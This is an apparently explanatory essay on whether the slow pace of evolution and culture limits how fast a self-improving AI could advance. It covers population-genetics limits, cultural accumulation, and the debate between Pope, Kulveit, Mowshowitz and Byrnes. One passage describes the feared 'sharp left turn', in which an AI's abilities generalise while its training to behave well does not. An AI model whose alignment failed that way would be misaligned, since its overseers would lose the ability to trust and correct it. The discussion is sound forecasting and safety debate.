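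The neuron example shows that the gains from changing the lower layers could be very large, since no study technique will provide a millionfold difference in speed. But this is a difference of degree, and it doesn't show that one gain will lead to another. Reaching the lower layers also isn't enough by itself. A compiler works directly on machine code, about as deep as software goes, and it runs out of improvements almost at once. Yudkowsky said in 2002 that changing the deeper layers takes more advanced intelligence. Hanson similarly says that the ability to change yourself doesn't bring the wisdom to do it usefully.

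In the same message, Yudkowsky defended the overall position of the 2002 paper but corrected several points. He would now call the growth of culture "accelerating" rather than "exponential". He was no longer sure that the last seven million years of hominid evolution had accelerated at all, though he still thought our ancestors had crossed some critical threshold. The paper had said that the elements of a content base interact "synergetically", which he now considered no better than "magically" because it explains nothing. He would no longer say that a seed AI *is* a strongly self-improving process, only that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

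The doubt about whether hominid evolution accelerated affects the definition most, because acceleration was the main sign of the positive feedback in the content base that weak self-improvement is supposed to involve. Without acceleration, the feedback may have been slight, or rising difficulty may have cancelled it out. Human evolution would then look more like the linear growth of the weak process with *d* = 0. By 2008 Yudkowsky described human evolution as "linear or mildly accelerating" and was again calling the growth of knowledge roughly exponential.

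### A difference of kind or of degree

The growth model can cover intermediate cases by setting the improver's power to P = I^s, where I is ability and *s* sets how strongly gains in ability feed back on the improver. A value of 0 keeps power constant, which gives the weak process, and a value of 1 makes power equal to ability, which gives the strong one. Results change smoothly between these values, with no point at which weak turns into strong. With constant difficulty, ability at time 50 is 6 when *s* is 0, about 12 when it is 0.5, about 58 when it is 0.9 and about 148 when it is 1.

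Human evolution probably had an *s* close to 0. Culture had a higher *s* if we count methods, tools and population as part of the improver. An AI that could redesign its own learning algorithms might come close to 1, but only if it understood them well enough to keep improving them. The distinction therefore seems to be one of degree, and a process's *s* can change over time.

A process that can change the machinery that does most of the improving still differs in structure from one that can't. Yudkowsky is right that inventing agriculture differs from rewriting your own source code, and that people should accept this before arguing about whether the results would be similar. But his wider argument needs only the claim that a process with little feedback on the improver is a poor guide to one with a lot, which doesn't require a sharp line between them. The model supports that claim when difficulty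 is constant, where the gap is between 6 and 148. When *d* is 2, the gap is between 2.5 and 3.3, and the slower process would be quite a good guide to the faster one, at least for a while.

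## Why natural selection is slow

Selection worked in much the same way throughout human evolution, so its pace depended on how quickly useful genes spread and how hard it was to find the next one. Some of the slowness comes from the way animals reproduce, which has no counterpart in software. The rest has causes that would slow any search for better designs, including one by an AI.

### How long a useful gene takes to spread

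A new mutation starts in a single individual. If its carriers have on average 1 + *s* times as many surviving offspring as the rest of the population, it has an advantage of *s*. Even a useful mutation usually disappears within a few generations, because its few carriers may die young or happen not to pass it on. When *s* is small and the population is large, the chance that the mutation spreads is about 2*s*, so about 94 out of 100 mutations with a 3% advantage disappear.

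The lucky ones eventually reach fixation, the point at which the whole population has them. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by about 1 + *s*. In a population of *N*, this ratio has to rise from about 1/*N* to about *N*, a factor of *N*², which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives the example of a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000:

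2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 = 2 × 13.12 / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years. A smaller population doesn't shorten this much, since a mutation would still take 768 generations to spread through 100,000 individuals. The size of the advantage matters far more. A mutation with a 0.3% advantage would take 8,750 generations to spread, and only 6 in 1,000 such mutations would spread at all.

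The mutation also has to occur. In mammals, copying errors change any particular DNA base about once in 100 million copies. A population of 500,000 carries a million copies of the genome, so a mutation at one particular base turns up about once in 100 generations. If only 6% of these spread, the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations, twice as long as the spread takes. With 10,000 breeding individuals, a common estimate for early humans, the wait is over 80,000 generations, or about two million years. Real waits are often much shorter, because many mutations may have the same effect, or a useful variant may already be present.

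These delays are specific to genetic evolution. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that every 2% improvement to car engines since the Model T had taken a thousand generations to adopt and had only a 4% chance of adoption. People sometimes overlook good ideas, but a developer who finds a better training method can use it in the next model.

### Improvements that depend on earlier ones

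Many useful genes can spread at the same time, so selection doesn't need a separate 875 generations for each improvement. But this doesn't work when one improvement depends on another. Suppose gene B helps only individuals who also have gene A. If B gives a 3% advantage alongside A, but only a tenth of the population has A, then B's average advantage is just 0.3%, and it will almost certainly die out. Sexual reproduction also keeps separating A and B when they occur together. B therefore has little chance of spreading until A is common, and a gene C that needs both has little chance until B is common too.

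Yudkowsky calls this limit "serial depth". If each step takes 875 generations, three in a row take 2,625, or about 66,000 years at 25 years per generation, however many other genes are spreading at the same time. Seven million years of hominid evolution is 280,000 generations, enough for a chain of 320 such steps, or perhaps 640 if each gene starts to spread once the previous one has reached half the population. Waiting for mutations would lower both figures. Stronger selection would shorten each step, but the steps would still have to happen in order. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even though hominids probably competed much more on intelligence than most animals do.

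Dependence can also develop later. Once B and C are common, a new version of A that relies on them can replace the old one. The resulting machine fails if any part is missing, although every step towards it was an improvement.

Engineers also have to make some changes in order, since a programmer can't tune a function that doesn't exist yet. But once change A works, the programmer can start on change B within minutes, without waiting for everyone else to install A. A small team might make 320 dependent changes to a program in a few months, though it would take much longer if each change needed a long experiment or a new factory.

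### Designs that selection rarely reaches

Freely rotating wheels are an example of a design that natural selection rarely produces, because each stage has to help the organism immediately. Wheels are very efficient, and ATP synthase, the protein machine that makes most of a cell's energy-carrying molecules, contains one. But Yudkowsky notes that they have evolved only a handful of times. A partial wheel is useless, and there is no obvious series of helpful steps by which living tissue could grow an axle that turns freely inside it. A human engineer doesn't need each stage to be useful, because they can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards.

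The genetic code is hard to change because many mutations would have to happen together. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets, called codons, stands for an amino acid or for "stop". A mutation that changed the meaning of one codon would alter every protein whose gene uses it, often thousands at once. Most of those proteins would get worse, so the mutant would probably die even if the new code were better in the long run. Switching safely would mean rewriting all the affected genes in the same generation. Even two particular mutations have about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of arising together in one copy of the genome. A population of 500,000 would wait around ten billion generations for them, unless one of the two was harmless alone and already present.

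Small changes to the genetic code have evolved, mostly in mitochondria and microbes, but nearly all life still uses a version billions of years old. In 2019 Jason Chin's laboratory in Cambridge replaced more than 18,000 codons in *E. coli* with others that have the same meaning, which freed three of the 64 codons for new uses.

Coordinated changes, such as replacing an old file format, are awkward for people too. But engineers have foresight, which blind search lacks, so they can plan the switch and keep the old version running until the new one works.

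### Blind and directed search

A puzzle gives some idea of how much foresight helps. A lock with 100 two-way switches has about 10³⁰ possible settings, and only one opens it. If the lock gives no feedback until every switch is right, a genius does no better than someone who sets the switches by tossing coins.

With a display that shows how many switches are right, a blind searcher can flip a random switch, keep the flip if the count rises and undo it otherwise. Starting with half the switches right, this takes about 450 tries on average. A searcher who works along the row, testing each switch once, needs at most 100. The display therefore makes blind search about 10²⁷ times faster, and planning makes it another four or five times faster. Natural selection benefits from the equivalent of a display whenever small genetic changes have small effects on survival.

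Planning helps more if the switches work in pairs and the display shows only how many pairs are completely right. The blind searcher gets stuck on any pair with both switches wrong, because flipping just one leaves the count unchanged. Real populations sometimes get past this, since useless mutations can spread by chance. A searcher who knows which switches belong together needs at most three tries per pair, or 150 in all, but an AI working on its own design might not have that knowledge.

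Ogbunugafor and Mian (2022) make a more biological comparison. They use the Moran model, in which selection and chance change the make-up of a fixed-size population as one individual at a time reproduces and another dies. They treat this process as an algorithm for learning which genotype is superior, and compare its efficiency with that of a Bayesian learner, which uses probability theory to decide how to sample the population. But finding the best of several genotypes on a simplified fitness landscape is much easier than inventing a new one. Neither this comparison nor the lock puzzle shows how much faster than selection a real engineer would be, which also depends on the resources each try takes and on how many tries a population can make at once.

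### How much information selection can add

The amount selection adds to the whole gene pool in a generation can also be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) considered two parents with 16 children, of whom only two survive to breed. That leaves one child in eight, which is three halvings, or three bits. Yudkowsky estimated that selection in mammals adds roughly one bit per generation to the entire gene pool, which all the genes under selection have to share.

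The argument goes back to earlier work, including a limit that Robert Worden derived in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates it as log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, where *n* is the average number of offspring per mating pair. The limit is one bit for four offspring and three bits for 16. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species has gained one bit. A species typically gains a few bits per generation at most, and any one part of the body, such as the brain, typically gains a small fraction of a bit.

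Worden's worked example gives an even lower rate. In it, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Only about one individual in 10¹² would have all 40 bits right by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At each stage, one individual in 16 has the four bits right by chance. With a 2% advantage, these individuals take about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation.

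Much of the slowness in this example again comes from assuming that the stages happen one after another. If the stages were independent, all ten could spread together in about 130 generations, at roughly 0.3 bits per generation. Worden says that sex could not speed up the spread of a new trait through a population. That is true of a single trait, but recombination lets many traits spread at once and end up in the same individuals.

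### A calculation that failed

Yudkowsky then estimated the amount of useful DNA that selection could protect from copying errors. He started from the rule that each harmful mutation eventually leads to one death, or one failure to breed. Assuming one bit of selection per generation and an error rate of one in 100 million per base, he concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million useful bases, or 25 megabytes, out of the 3 billion bases in the human genome.

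Yudkowsky wrote a short simulation to check his calculation, but it didn't give the result he expected. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that holds generally, selection could maintain the entire human genome. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation and added a warning to the post.

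One death can remove many harmful mutations at once, so it is a mistake to count a separate death for each, according to LessWrong's summary of the dispute. Suppose the average individual carries 100 harmful mutations. With random mating, the number typically varies by about 10 either way. If the half with the most mutations fails to breed, the parents will carry about eight fewer than the population average.

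Watkins derived the same inverse-square law mathematically in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. In his thought experiment, an imprisoned geneticist can send messages only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them for a colleague to catch and sequence. The largest message one fly can carry measures how much information selection can put into a genome. Without sex, this limit scales only with the inverse of the mutation rate, with a small contribution from population size. With sex, it can scale with the inverse square, but only in populations larger than about 1/(4*u*), where *u* is the mutation rate. At human mutation rates, that threshold is about 25 million. Early humans had only 10,000 or so breeding individuals, so the inverse-square law probably didn't apply to them in full.

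Yudkowsky still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the evidence, because we don't see species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and dogs don't seem more complex than dinosaurs. These observations are some evidence of how fast evolution usually goes, but much weaker evidence of a speed limit, since evolution could also be slow because useful mutations are rare or a species is already well adapted.

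### MacKay's model and Worden's reply

The physicist David MacKay had already challenged the one-bit limit in 1999, and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation without recombination, and on the order of √*G* bits with it.

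The square root comes from the spread between individuals. In a random population with *G* = 100 million, the number of good bits typically differs from the average by about 5,000. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 4,000. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so selection can produce a similar gain in the next generation. Without recombination, the population soon consists of near-copies of a few successful individuals, with little variation left to select from.

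Counting good bits overstates the initial pace. By Watkins's measure, those first 4,000 good bits amount to only about half a bit of information, because each of the 100 million positions is still barely more likely to be good than bad. But the advantage builds up over time. If recombination keeps restoring the variation, the model needs about 20,000 generations to make nearly all the bits good, an average of 5,000 bits per generation. MacKay's result therefore holds under a stricter definition of information, at least within the model.

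Worden replied in 2022 that the model is irrelevant to any living species because the effects of genes on fitness do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme to work, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. How a protein folds depends on its sequence in complicated ways, and an eye or a brain works only if many parts fit together. Good variants are also much rarer than bad ones, and the model leaves out the time it takes to find them.

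The point about products is a weak objection when each gene has a small effect. Ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, so removing the worse half works much as it does in MacKay's model. All-or-nothing dependence is a better objection, because most partial combinations then give no advantage, leaving selection little to rank. Which description is more accurate probably depends on the trait. Studies of human genomes have found that many traits, such as height, depend on large numbers of genes with small effects. MacKay's model is a reasonable rough description of those traits, while Worden's picture seems better for a new organ.

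### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that holds however the genes interact. They compare a population that evolves under selection with one that changes only through other processes, such as mutation and chance. Information, in their sense, measures how far selection shifts the probabilities of the possible outcomes. In one generation it can increase by at most

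*k* × *N* × *C* bits

where *N* is the population size and *C* measures how much individuals differ in fitness. If the better half of the population has all the offspring, *C* is 1. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual species, and 2 for sexual ones if selection acts on both parents. A sexual population of 10,000 with *C* = 1 could therefore gain up to 20,000 bits in a generation.

The older limits were about *N* times lower because Worden and the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who had proposed a similar limit in 1961, used models that left out chance. In such models selection makes the outcome certain, which takes more *C* per bit. In a population of 100, you could guarantee that a new gene spreads by letting only its one carrier breed. Picking one individual out of 100 gives 6.6 bits and uses 6.6 units of *C*, or one unit per bit. If selection instead makes the gene only slightly more likely to spread,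 each unit of *C* can yield up to 100 bits. The gain per gene is tiny, but thousands of genes can gain at once.

In one simulation, forty individuals each had 1,000 genes with small, equal effects on a single trait. Selection affected each gene so weakly that it accounted for only 0.088 bits of information per gene, but together the genes held 88 bits, at a cost of 0.0012 per generation.

The proof uses standard population models and gives only an upper limit. A population approaches that limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Part of the selection always goes to removing new harmful mutations, and selection that changes direction can undo earlier gains. Hledík and colleagues give the example of an effective population of 10,000 with *C* set at 0.03, which gives 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could specify 10% of the human genome. They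 think this probably didn't happen, because some of the selection was probably strong and some of it probably reversed. But the example shows that no known law of population genetics limits selection to one bit per generation.

### Seven million years of hominid evolution

Over the 280,000 generations since roughly the time of the split from chimpanzees, the competing rates give very different totals:

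| Bits per generation | Where the rate comes from | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | Worden's sense-organ example | about 1 kilobyte |
| 1 | Yudkowsky's estimate for mammals | 35 kilobytes |
| 600 | Hledík and colleagues' human example | 21 megabytes |
| 10,000 | MacKay's model with *G* = 100 million | 350 megabytes |

Thirty-five kilobytes is about the size of a long essay, and that much information would have to cover changes to the legs, skin and immune system as well as the brain. At MacKay's rate, the limit is hardly a constraint, because the total is 28 times the size of the whole genome in the model.

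These totals do not count altered DNA letters, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He compared evolution to a programmer who can choose only a limited number of bits while many others change at random or follow from earlier ones. The finished program could contain far more working code than the programmer chose. Yudkowsky agreed that a copied gene can give rise to a second useful protein with fewer selected changes than its length would suggest. So even if the one-bit limit were right, 35 kilobytes of selection could account for much more working DNA.

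Worden uses the low limit to argue that human brains contain very little new design. Animal brains have evolved for over 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If the brain received a tenth of a bit in each, the total is at most 10 million bits. The rapid growth of the human brain took only about two million years, less than 1% of that time, so Worden concludes that we share about 99% of our brain design with other primates. (He counts the two million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. At 25 years it is 80,000, which doesn't change the argument much.)

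He also rejects the idea, which Noam Chomsky and others have defended, that the capacity for language appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years. If it needed 24 bits of new design, the chance that someone in a population of about 8,000 would have all 24 right is about 1 in 2,000. But 200,000 years is 8,000 generations, so if each gave the population a fresh chance, we should expect this to happen about four times. The calculation rules out a sudden change of 40 or 50 bits much more convincingly than one of 24.

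The claim that selection is slow is easier to defend from fixation times and serial dependence than from a limit on information. Improvements that each depend on the previous one take thousands of generations to accumulate, even under fairly strong selection. But selection can adjust many genes at once, and how much information it can add that way is uncertain by a factor of thousands. Human brains may still contain little new design, since their anatomy is so similar to that of chimpanzee brains, but we can't infer this from the number of generations alone.

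In his 2006 reply to Baum, Yudkowsky assumed the one-bit rate and thought it plausible, given that rate, that much of the human mind's "software" is cultural. But he didn't think culture alone could produce a human mind, and gave the example of the bonobo Kanzi, who learned some interesting parts of human culture but was far from ready for college.

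## Culture: fast change with the same brain

Culture is weakly self-improving by Yudkowsky's 2002 definition, because it leaves the brain about as capable as before. Yet culture accumulated improvements much faster than genes did. It is the clearest known case of a new mechanism changing the pace of improvement, so AI forecasters have often argued about it.

The brain has changed a little. The early *Homo sapiens* of Jebel Irhoud had brains of about modern size but a longer, lower shape, and the rounder modern shape seems to have become standard only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But farming began only about 480 generations ago, which is too recent for a new gene with even a 3% advantage to have spread through a large population. Selection can also shift many existing genes slightly, but genetic change probably explains very little of the difference between the first farmers and the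 people who built computers.

### How much faster culture is

Culture has an advantage over natural selection because people can look for solutions on purpose and share them with strangers, but culture can also stay the same for a long time. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) gives the example of the Japanese sword, which smiths made in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years.

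Perreault measured the difference in pace by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Both kinds of change look faster over short periods, partly because reversals cancel out over long ones, so he compared them over equal periods. Over one year, artefacts changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals. Over 1,000 years they changed 5.7 times as fast, with a typical artefact dimension changing by 42% and a typical animal dimension by 6%. If his fitted trends held for a million years, artefacts would still change only about 22 times as fast.

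A later study found no clear difference between the pace of cultural and biological change. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues tracked traits in about 17,000 hit songs, 2,200 car models, 2,200 novels and 170,000 medical articles. The traits changed about as fast as those of Darwin's finches and three other animals that biologists had chosen to study because they evolve quickly.

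Neither study measured what people could do. An arrowhead can stay the same length while the people who make it learn to write, and you can't tell much about a car's engine from its wheelbase. The modest ratios are therefore weak evidence about how fast human abilities grew, but they show that "culture is faster" can mean very different things depending on what you measure.

### Pope's bottleneck argument

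The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave a much larger number in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new fields but its training to behave well does not. People who expect this often point to humans, whose abilities grew quickly after millions of years of slow evolution. Pope argued that we can't infer anything about AI from the human case.

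He begins with an ordinary animal species. Each generation learns a great deal, but everything it learned is lost when it dies. Only genes are passed on, and selection changes those slightly. In humans, culture also passes on some of the learning, so the next generation has better material to learn from.

Even a small share of this learning adds up to a lot. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers a low estimate, and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

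2 × 20 × 31.6 million ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time evolution takes to make one. If one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the shared culture, that is still 126,000 updates per generation. Pope rounds this to culture being about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The calculation assumes that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, but the estimates of what selection can do make this doubtful. If each brain update adds one bit, culture gains 126,000 bits per generation. That is 126,000 times the one bit that Yudkowsky allowed natural selection, but only 210 times the 600 bits in the human example from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, and about 13 times the 10,000 bits in MacKay's model. On the other hand, Pope counts only one brain, and millions of people learn at once, although most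 learn the same things. The figure of 100,000 is an illustration. Still, culture gains more bits per generation than genes do under all of these assumptions.

On this account, brains had always learned quickly, but what they learned was lost at death. Human abilities jumped when people found a way around this bottleneck, so learning itself did not have to improve suddenly.

Pope then argues that AI developers have no such bottleneck, because they put a large share of their compute into a single big model. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of tiny models with slightly different designs, let each one take billions of learning steps, delete them all and make one small adjustment to the design. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubted that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute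 as the final training run. That may not be typical, since the research group Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. But even a ratio of ten to one would be far smaller than a billion to one.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which seems similar to the way an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much compute as the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even reusing all of their training would not save much.

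Pope concludes that if we understand why humans advanced so fast, and the reason doesn't apply to AI, we should not use evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. He still thinks AI could improve quickly if AIs did AI research, with a sharp speed-up around the time they contributed more than people, or if they sought out new data, for instance by running their own biology experiments. He expects a smaller jump from these than from culture, because neither would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

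### Was lost learning the bottleneck?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, objected that other animals don't lose everything at death either. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Passing on information this way is so useful that it has evolved many times, and Kulveit therefore finds it suspicious that such a large gain was still available when humans appeared.

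He also points to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of monkey cortex, which suggests to him that monkeys could copy a great deal of behaviour. This is weak evidence, because researchers discovered these cells in macaques, which rarely imitate new actions.

Kulveit suggests that the important event may have been the start of a second evolutionary process, in which ideas compete and spread between brains. An idea spreads if each person who has it passes it on to more than one other person on average, as a nuclear reaction grows when *k* is above 1. Once ideas crossed that threshold, this process ran faster than genetic evolution and found things like fire, language and trade.

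To show why the difference matters, Kulveit imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on 128 bits for millions of years before anyone found the string. A small discovery would then have caused a sudden jump, and we couldn't rule out a similar discovery for AI. Kulveit doesn't claim this happened. He argues that Pope's conclusion depends on an understanding of the human case that we don't have.

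Pope replied that the animals' channels were already full. Those channels give each generation a fixed head start over genes alone, whereas in humans the head start keeps growing. Kulveit doubted that capacity was the limit. He compared language to connecting modems to an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry far more.

Research on animals gives Pope some support on the first point. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures and with other ways in which parents affect their offspring, such as chemical marks that change how genes work. Several of these systems accumulate changes. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of leafcutter ants. A new queen starts her colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and after millions of years the ants' fungus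 differs genetically from its wild relatives. But all the animal systems eventually reach some constraint and stop developing, while human culture keeps going.

The same research counts against Pope's explanation, though. Morgan and Feldman concluded that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so better copying alone probably doesn't explain why human culture kept accumulating. Morgan suspects that other animals can't easily imagine long sequences or goals within goals. He told ASU News that making breakfast for his sons means getting out the pots, adding the ingredients in the right order and cooking them properly, each with its own smaller steps.

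That explanation is still a hypothesis, and biologists disagree about how close other animals come. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) describes an experiment in which bees had to make two moves to open a box of food, with no reward after the first. No bee worked this out by itself. The experimenters could train demonstrator bees only by adding a temporary reward for the first move, but a third of the untrained bees then learned both moves from the demonstrators. So bees can learn something from other bees that they couldn't discover alone, although here people had taught the first bees the solution.

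Bighorn sheep seem to have improved their own migrations. According to the review *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, herds that people had moved to new areas did not migrate at first. Over decades and generations, they migrated further and got better at finding fresh grazing higher up. But *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) notes that animals typically get better at using one phenomenon, while many human inventions combine several. A bow and arrow, for example, combines the spring of bent wood with the sharpness of a stone point. This gives people many more ways to keep improving, because they can combine each new discovery with all the old ones.

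Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, probably gives the best account of what Pope left out. Culture advances when people produce and share ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Pope's argument covers the sharing but not the selecting and building. Byrnes points out that if you locked some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. They can tell which ideas make sense, and they get better at this with practice.

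An AI that has learned from everything people have written already benefits from past culture. It could go much further if it could also judge new ideas and keep building on the good ones without human help. Byrnes rejects the idea that humans made a single jump that is now over, because people are still judging new ideas and building on the good ones. He agrees with Pope, though, that AI training differs too much from evolution for detailed lessons from evolution to apply to AI.

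AI also had at least one bottleneck much like the loss of learning at death. Kulveit noted that GPT-4 didn't retain anything new you explained to it once you opened a new chat. A popular model has millions of conversations, but later models can't use any new results from them unless someone saves those results. Developers can store notes or train new models on old conversations, so this may be easier to fix than the loss of learning at death was. But it is hard to predict how much AI would gain from a complete fix.

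### Evidence from a case with a known cause

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made an objection that applies even if Pope's explanation is correct. If civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably have taken this as evidence against sudden jumps in AI. The sudden rise that actually happened must therefore be at least some evidence for them.

This is correct as a point about probability, but an explanation can still make the evidence much weaker. Suppose sudden jumps are either common or rare when learning systems improve, and you would give a jump in human history a 50% chance if they are common and a 10% chance if they are rare. Seeing a jump then favours the hypothesis that they are common by five to one. If you learn that evolution had an unusual bottleneck, which made a jump fairly likely either way, those chances might become 50% and 40%, and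 the jump would favour that hypothesis by only 1.25 to one.

Pope's conclusion holds only if that ratio falls all the way to one to one. That would require a complete explanation of the human case, which nobody has because researchers still disagree about what made culture open-ended. The human case is therefore still evidence that a change of mechanism can greatly speed up progress, but weaker evidence than the dramatic history suggests.

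Mowshowitz also thought that the ways Pope himself says AI could improve quickly look a lot like culture. AIs that help train better AIs resemble people who teach other people, and AIs that look for useful data resemble people who write textbooks. He asked why research wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a human researcher's job, only faster and in many copies. Pope's argument about bottlenecks in evolution doesn't address this question, because it concerns how developers train a single model, not how quickly they find better ways to train the next one.

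### Did culture improve the improver?

Baum saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. He thought that culture had changed thinking itself, which would mean that the brain is not the fixed improver assumed so far. One of his examples was theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. He suggested that this is a complicated mental program, and that people extended the version they got from evolution by thinking about the problem and passing on their partial progress, for instance in bedtime stories and fiction. Language let them share such programs, and he thought this was enough to explain the gap between humans and apes.

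In reply, Yudkowsky compared cultural instructions to sequences of levers to pull on a very complex machine that we didn't build. Advice to try to disprove your own theories may make you a better thinker, but only because your brain can already understand and apply it. Early AI researchers wrote programs based on what they knew about how to be a scientist, but the programs were not scientists, because that knowledge relied on mental machinery that the researchers couldn't see in themselves.

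He also answered the point that a child who grows up without other people may not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. A child who grows up in total darkness ends up blind, but this doesn't mean that light contains the design of the visual system. Genes build a visual system that needs light to develop properly, and they could equally build a mind that needs other people.

These replies show that culture needs a human brain to work on, but not that the brain is equally good at making discoveries whatever culture it learns. The second point matters more for the question of weak and strong self-improvement.

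The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives reasons to think that individual brains are less impressive than they look. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861 after living partly on a plant called nardoo. Local people ate nardoo safely, but the explorers hadn't learned to prepare it properly. Henrich thinks people survive mainly by copying others who do well, often without knowing why a method works.

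Laboratory experiments give this some support. Maxime Derex and colleagues had chains of people adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of them did not improve. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* still treats the role of causal reasoning as an open question, since such results don't rule out that understanding helps.

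If knowledge can grow this way, the improver is a whole population of brains. Larger populations produce more new ideas and lose fewer old ones. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tasmania, where people lost some complex tools, perhaps because the population was too small and isolated to keep the skills going. Experiments with paper planes, hand-axes and baskets, reviewed in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), suggest that improvements accumulate more readily with teaching or language and in larger or partly connected groups. People have got better at teaching over time, and writing and printing have connected more of them, so culture has improved some of the ways it accumulates.

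In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book, Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argue that culture also produced some of the mental mechanisms people use to learn from one another. Heyes calls such mechanisms "cognitive gadgets". She distinguishes the grist of culture, the knowledge people pass on, from the mills that process it. In Yudkowsky's definition, grist belongs to the content base and mills belong to the improver. If people inherit some of their mills through culture, gains in the content base have made the improver more capable.

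Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for us to have evolved a brain system for reading. Yet people who learn to read develop a patch of visual cortex that specialises in written words, and they can then learn from people they will never meet. Heyes thinks imitation, theory of mind and even language are gadgets of the same general kind, which is much more controversial.

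Some evidence about theory of mind comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that older signers, who had learned an early form of the language with few signs for mental states, often failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do. Younger signers, who had learned a richer version, did better. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and improved at the task, though their genes and basic brain structure had not changed. The groups were small, but the results are roughly what we would expect if Baum's claim were true.

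Genes still matter a great deal. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not pick up the full set of gadgets, and Heyes accepts that humans are born with more sociable temperaments and more powerful general learning than other apes. In tests by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. That advantage could be innate or come from two years of living with people who constantly teach them, so the result fits both Henrich's view and Heyes's.

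Culture has probably been a partly strong form of self-improvement. Reading, mathematics and the habit of testing ideas have made people better at finding things out, and some of their discoveries were better methods of discovery. But this feedback improved only what a brain can learn. Every child has to learn these skills again, which takes years, and nobody could use them to get faster neurons or a larger working memory.

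Yudkowsky's classification therefore understates how much culture resembles AI. Some of culture's acceleration probably came from the kind of feedback he attributed only to seed AI, so culture is a somewhat better guide to strong self-improvement than he allowed. But it can't show how much faster progress would have been if people could also have redesigned the brain.

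## The argument that nature's pace sets no ceiling

No animal has ever been able to redesign its own brain, so the natural record contains no example of a mind improving its own machinery. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that we therefore can't read a speed limit for AI off that record. He made the case in pieces over several pages, but it comes down to this:

1. Evolution and culture are weakly self-improving processes.
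2. Their pace depended on features of their improvers. Natural selection has no foresight, for example, and brains run on neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second.
3. An engineered improver need not share these features.
4. The pace of evolution and culture therefore sets no limit on the pace of an AI that improves itself.

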